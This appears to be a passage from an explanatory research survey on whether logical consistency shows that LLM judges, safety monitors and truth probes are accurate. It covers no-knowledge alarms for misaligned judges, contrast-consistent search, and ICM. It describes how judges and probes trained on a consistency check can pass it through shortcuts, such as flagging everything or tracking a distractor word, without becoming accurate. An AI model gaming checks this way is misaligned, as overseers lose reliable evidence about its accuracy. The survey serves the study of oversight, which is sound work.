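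The researchers tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 families on 400 answers from SimpleQA and 400 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Half of the answers were correct. They counted "both" and "neither" as abstentions and scored only the remaining verdicts. This method raised the macro-averaged F1 score by 0.062 on average compared with asking once whether an answer was true or false, but it used about twice as many tokens, and the judges gave a definite verdict on only 54% of the answers.

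The comparison is uneven because the ordinary judge had to answer every question, while the two-prompt judge could skip the hard ones. The larger models scored 0.657 on SimpleQA when asked once, and 0.736 with two prompts on the 58% of answers they didn't skip. If we treat these scores as rough accuracy rates and assume that the second prompt improved no verdicts, the ordinary judge would be right about 74% of the time on the answers the two-prompt judge kept and 55% on the others, barely better than guessing. The results are what we would expect if the method only identifies doubtful verdicts, which would still be useful to anyone who can pass those cases to a person.

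The meaning of an abstention depends on the model. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), an extended version of the paper, breaks down some of the SimpleQA results by model family. The GPT models returned "both" for 59.0% of answers and "neither" for about 0.1%. The Claude models returned "both" for 19.6% and "neither" for 30.4%. All the models received the same questions, so the difference probably reflects how readily each model answers yes to whatever a prompt asks, as well as its knowledge.

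The extended version also describes a program that reasons about the safety of medicines. It starts with 228 statements, derives another 712 from general rules, and has a language model check the results. It found 92 conflicts, including one over a derived conclusion that opioids are not addictive. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a single conflict would make all the program's conclusions worthless. The researchers use a paraconsistent logic, which prevents this, so the program can flag the disputed statements and continue to reason with the rest.

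### What a disagreement between two judges proves

Verdicts from different judges can also conflict. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses such conflicts to set an upper bound on the judges' accuracy without an answer key.

Suppose two monitors label the same ten responses as safe or unsafe, and disagree on four. In each of those four cases one monitor is wrong, so together they made at least four errors in 20 verdicts. They can't both be 90% accurate, because that would allow only two errors. In general, if two judges disagree on a share d of the items, then:

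average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

The same limit applies to two methods of using a single judge. With the prompt that required written verdicts, Gemma's verdict on the full list of rules differed from its combined verdicts on the separate rules in 72% of cases. If each scenario has one correct verdict on the ruleset, at least one of the methods was wrong in at least 36% of cases. This holds whether or not context should affect the meaning of a rule, because both methods are meant to produce a verdict on the whole ruleset.

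Corrada-Emmanuel extends the idea to three labels, with a separate accuracy requirement for each. In the example, two judges compare 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, and for each pair a judge can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or declare a tie. The answer key is unknown, but there are 351 possible combinations of how many times each label appears in it. For each combination, a judge's possible numbers of correct verdicts must satisfy a set of linear conditions. For example, a judge that declared three ties can't be right about more than three ties. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such problems, can determine whether both judges could meet the requirements. The alarm sounds if they can't do so under any combination.

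The verdicts came from GPT-4 and a panel of the researchers who built MT-Bench:

| Judge | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Panel | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Whatever the answer key, GPT-4 and the panel cannot both be right about at least 70% of the pairs under each label. GPT-4 preferred the second answer only ten times, so to reach 70%, the key could contain at most 14 pairs where the second answer is better (10/14 is 71%, but 10/15 is 67%). The panel preferred the first answer four times and declared three ties, which limits the key to five pairs where the first answer is better and four ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs.

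The paper also states that the alarm sounds even for a requirement of more than 50%, but its own counts contradict this. If the panel's verdicts were all correct, GPT-4 would be right about three of the four pairs where the first answer was better, ten of the 18 where the second was, and all three ties, so both judges would exceed 50% on every label. Both did fall below 50% on one label when compared with the votes of human experts, but their disagreement alone doesn't prove this.

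A correctly calculated alarm has no false positives as long as a valid answer key exists. It can't identify which judge is wrong, because a different judge may be wrong under a different key. A majority vote is a poor way to decide. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, the majority of four judges matched human labels on only 69.5% of disputed verdicts.

The alarm also can't detect an error that all the judges share. When the four judges in that study were unanimous, they matched the human labels 96.6% of the time, and their verdicts alone would not reveal the 3.4% of cases where they didn't.

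The answer key may be wrong, or there may be no single correct answer. Human judges agree on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests treating a proposed answer key as one more judge. If two judges together don't set off the alarm but adding the key does, the error may be in the judges' verdicts or in the key, and logic can't determine which.

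## Does consistency show that a judge is right?

A violation rate sets a minimum for a judge's error rate but hardly any maximum, because wrong verdicts can agree with each other.

### The errors that violations prove

Suppose a judge sees 100 sentence pairs in both orders and labels 20 of them a contradiction in only one order. Contradiction is symmetric, so at least one verdict on each of those 20 pairs is wrong. The judge therefore made at least 20 errors in 200 verdicts, an error rate of at least 10%.

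If each group contains k verdicts and no two groups share a verdict, then:

error rate ≥ global violation rate / k

A chain rule uses three verdicts, so a violation rate of 20% proves an error rate of at least 6.7%.

When groups share verdicts, one error can break a rule many times. Suppose a judge wrongly decides that A entails B, and the tester combines this verdict with 100 sentences that contradict B but not A. All 100 groups then break a chain rule, although only one of the 201 verdicts is wrong. The safe minimum number of errors is then the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to remove every violation. The one-third rule still works if every verdict appears in equally many triples, as it does when a judge compares every pair in a set of answers.

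These minimums hold only if the true answers follow the rule and each text keeps the same meaning throughout. A judge that interprets a text differently after the swap can break the rule without making an error. If only 60% of violations are real faults, as in the hand check by Cho and colleagues, the minimum error rate implied by a 20% violation rate on mirrored pairs falls from 10% to 6%.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether two texts contradict each other, the relation is exact. If the two verdicts conflict, exactly one is wrong. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Therefore:

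error rate = v / 2 + b

Here v is the violation rate and b is the share of pairs on which both verdicts are wrong. The check measures v but not b, so a judge with a violation rate of 20% could have an error rate from 10% to 90%.

If errors in the two orders were independent, v would be enough. A judge that is better than chance and has a violation rate of 20% would then have an error rate of about 11%. But a judge that misunderstands a text in one order will often misunderstand it in the other. The results of Jiang and Zhai, who reworded statements about people's positions in a line, can be used to calculate how many errors a check misses:

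| Model | Violation rate | Minimum error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort, 2,048 people | 33% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33% | 16.5% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort, 2,048 people | 17.5% | 8.8% | 41% |

The gap between the last two columns is b, the share of pairs with two wrong verdicts. It is 4% in the first row and about 32% in the last.

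### Consistent judges that are wrong

A judge that always returns neutral fails self-entailment but never breaks contradiction symmetry or the four chain rules. A judge that always returns entailment passes all of these checks, so a tester would need another one to catch it, such as the rule that if A entails B, then A contradicts the negation of B.

A judge can also reason perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a fact-checker relies only on an encyclopedia published in 1900. If the encyclopedia doesn't contradict itself, the fact-checker's verdicts can satisfy every rule of logic, but many of its verdicts about later events will be wrong. The rules of logic hold in every possible situation, so checking verdicts against them can't show which situation is the real one.

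People can be consistent and wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts and asked which post a man had probably written. The participants' answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test pairs. The consistency was probably automatic, because picking one of two posts also rejects the other.

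Chen and colleagues tested whether judges that ignore irrelevant changes also notice relevant ones. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others made a claim too broad (for example, by extending a result from one basin to all basins) or too confident (for example, by removing "may"). Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict.

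The researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge would be stable when the style changed. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A different cut-off would probably have made them more sensitive but less stable.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an attempt to find the truth through consistency alone. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it to recover what a language model has learned about the truth even when its output is false. It uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text:

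1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that converts the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

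Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term checks consistency under negation and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05. The loss is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

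CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead a model called UnifiedQA by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still scored 83.8% using the same model's activations.

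A probe that is wrong about every question can also have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues therefore tried both ways of reading each probe and used labels to pick the more accurate one, which they reported. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the correct reading without labels.

### Why other features also satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the problem extends beyond direction, because a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no feature of a question. Let h be such a feature, for example whether the question contains the letter "e", with a value of 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h detects only the letter "e", yet its loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

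They also prove that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers. The conversion replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value on each question where the answer should change. This leaves a symmetrical version of the loss unchanged.

These proofs show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments in which they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes perfectly identified which word had been added.

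In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice's earlier answers showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

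Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could have succeeded just by detecting whether the word she used matched the proposed answer. Either way, the probe satisfied the negation rule without tracking the truth.

They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use the negation rule. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. The rule may therefore have contributed little to CCS's success, much of which may have come from the paired statements.

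One response is to remove the distracting feature before training. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If "Banana" and "Shed" form separate clusters, normalising removes the average difference between them. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a limited scale in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and found that it did not change their overall conclusions.

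Those conclusions are mostly negative. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods on political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the task was to judge accuracy, every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Such failures are hard to notice in practice because people use these methods where they have no labels to check the answers against.

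Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated consistency rules to have the same weakness. Representing the beliefs of many people and groups helps a language model predict what people write, and those beliefs can also be consistent.

### Training on labels that fit together

Wen and colleagues obtained much better results by combining logical consistency with a second requirement, that a model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

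U = α × P − I

P is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the other labelled items. I is the number of conflicts between labels, and α sets the balance between the two. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few items, usually eight.
2. Choose another item and give it the label that the model finds most likely, based on the items labelled so far.
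3. If this causes a conflict, consider the consistent ways to label the conflicting items and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks from 10 to 0.01 during the search.

Early in the search, a change that lowers U by 5 has about a 61% chance of being kept, which helps the search escape from a bad start. Later, such a change has almost no chance of being kept.

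For example, two of the items might be "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse. The consistency rule requires one to be true and the other false, but doesn't determine which. The model's existing concept of harmlessness favours honesty, so the prediction score can choose between the two labellings, which the CCS loss can't do.

The researchers then used the labels to train or prompt Llama 3.1 models. The table compares their accuracy with that of other methods:

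| Task | Human or reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade mathematical solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Recognise common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Choose the better answer (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Identify the blog post by a man | 80.5% | 77.0% | – | 79.7% |

ICM's lead on Alpaca is less surprising than it looks, because each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people.

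Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers and trained a reward model on those labels, starting from the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about 79% on RewardBench, lower than a reward model trained on human labels for the same pairs. The gap came largely from two difficult sets of items, on which the model trained on human labels scored 66% and most of the others scored close to chance.

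They then trained one chatbot with each reward model. The two chatbots scored about equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave these scores, so they may miss faults that the reward models share. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the experiment that used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that version, the chatbot trained without human labels was better overall.

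ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. They say that people must still specify the task and check how the model interprets it.

### Where the accuracy comes from

When Wen and colleagues removed the logical consistency rule from ICM, accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the algorithm nearly always gave every item the same label. They conclude that ICM's success comes mostly from predictability and that the rule mainly prevents such uniform labeling.

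A 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues attributes more of the benefit to consistency and less to the elaborate search. They had a model label some items, removed the conflicts, and used the resulting labels as examples for another round of labelling. These labels, as examples in a prompt, recovered 83% to 100% of the improvement that correct labels gave. But even random labels recovered 53% to 93%, probably because they showed the model what the task was. These benchmarks are therefore fairly easy tests for any such method.

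The follow-up also found that ICM's consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the true labels. The rule required two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their reference labels matched, and opposite labels if not. Suppose one answer names London as Europe's biggest city that isn't a national capital, and another names Rome. At most one of these answers can be true, so if the rule requires the same label for both, both must be false. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not a fair result for a method without labels.

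Increasing the training set from roughly 2,000 items to about 30,000 raised accuracy by about ten percentage points when the labels were correct, but mostly didn't help the simpler unsupervised methods. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at the larger size, partly because of the computation it requires.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

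coherence = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ given a₁) + log P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Favouring coherent answers provably gives the best guaranteed accuracy, within a certain family of methods, when the model's expectations closely match the process that produced the true answers. The supervision then comes from the model's training text. If a false belief is more common or prominent in that text than the true one, the most coherent answers may also be false.

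### Do more consistent judges tend to be more accurate?

Feng and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, which suggest that consistency and accuracy rise together across judges of very different ability. Better models probably have both fewer conflicting verdicts (v) and fewer pairs with two wrong verdicts (b).

This doesn't make consistency a reliable way to choose between two judges. In the same study, the small Qwen3 4B broke the swap rule on 38.8% of hard pairs, compared with 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, a generally much stronger model.

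The judge that Norman and colleagues found was highly repeatable but inaccurate, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar case. Llama 3 8B repeated its score exactly for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%, but Llama's scores agreed less with human ratings. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.03 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen. These studies tested repetition, which is an easier test than a logical check because a judge can pass it by repeating the same mistake.

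The choice of rule matters too. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores, which measure how far forecasts are from what actually happened. Two checks on conditional probability correlated strongly with the Brier score. One of them requires that:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. But it fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. A forecaster that answers 100% to everything passes the conditional check and fails the negation check. Checks that catch different lazy strategies are therefore more informative together, and Paleka and colleagues found that combining checks seemed to strengthen the correlation.

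### Does training on a check spoil it as a test?

Consistency is evidence of accuracy mainly because better judges tend to be more consistent without being trained for it. Training a judge to pass a consistency check can break this link, because the judge may learn an easier way to pass than becoming more accurate. CCS is the clearest example, because it trains a probe on a loss that is a consistency check. A probe that detects the word "Banana" can minimise that loss, so a low loss is not evidence that a probe detects truth.

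Judges can take similar shortcuts. Li and colleagues' consistency losses reduced violations partly by making contradiction verdicts rare, and one judge that Liao and colleagues trained for consistency flagged almost every response.

A set of labels can also be consistent but wrong. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing. ICM repairs conflicts between labels as it runs, so the labels were probably still almost perfectly consistent when most of them were wrong.

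Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, come closest to measuring the effect directly. They asked models to predict how people in a given country or political group would answer survey questions, and put example answers in the prompt. Some prompts used the groups' real majority answers, and others used answers that ICM had chosen. The resulting accuracy was almost the same:

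| Survey | Real answers | ICM's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| OpinionQA | 81.0% | 81.9% |

But when the researchers asked about a question's two opposing options separately, the models with ICM's examples gave logically consistent answers more often. Choosing examples for coherence therefore improved consistency but hardly improved accuracy compared with using real answers. A tester who compared the models only on consistency would have overestimated their difference in accuracy.

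Coherence still had some value. When Mahbub and colleagues randomly changed some of ICM's labels, keeping the number of correct labels the same but making the set less coherent, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points. Coherent examples seem to convey a group's outlook better than less coherent examples that are equally accurate.

Training a judge on ordinary preference data may make it more consistent without making it more accurate. Feng and colleagues found that five of six specialised judges were more consistent than the models they were built from. M-Prometheus 7B broke the swap rule on 52.8% of hard pairs, compared with 81.5% for its base model. They present this as evidence that specialised training usually produces better judgments. But they found the correlation between consistency and accuracy in 13 general-purpose models, and it may not hold for judges that learned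 a consistent shortcut in training, such as always preferring the longer answer.
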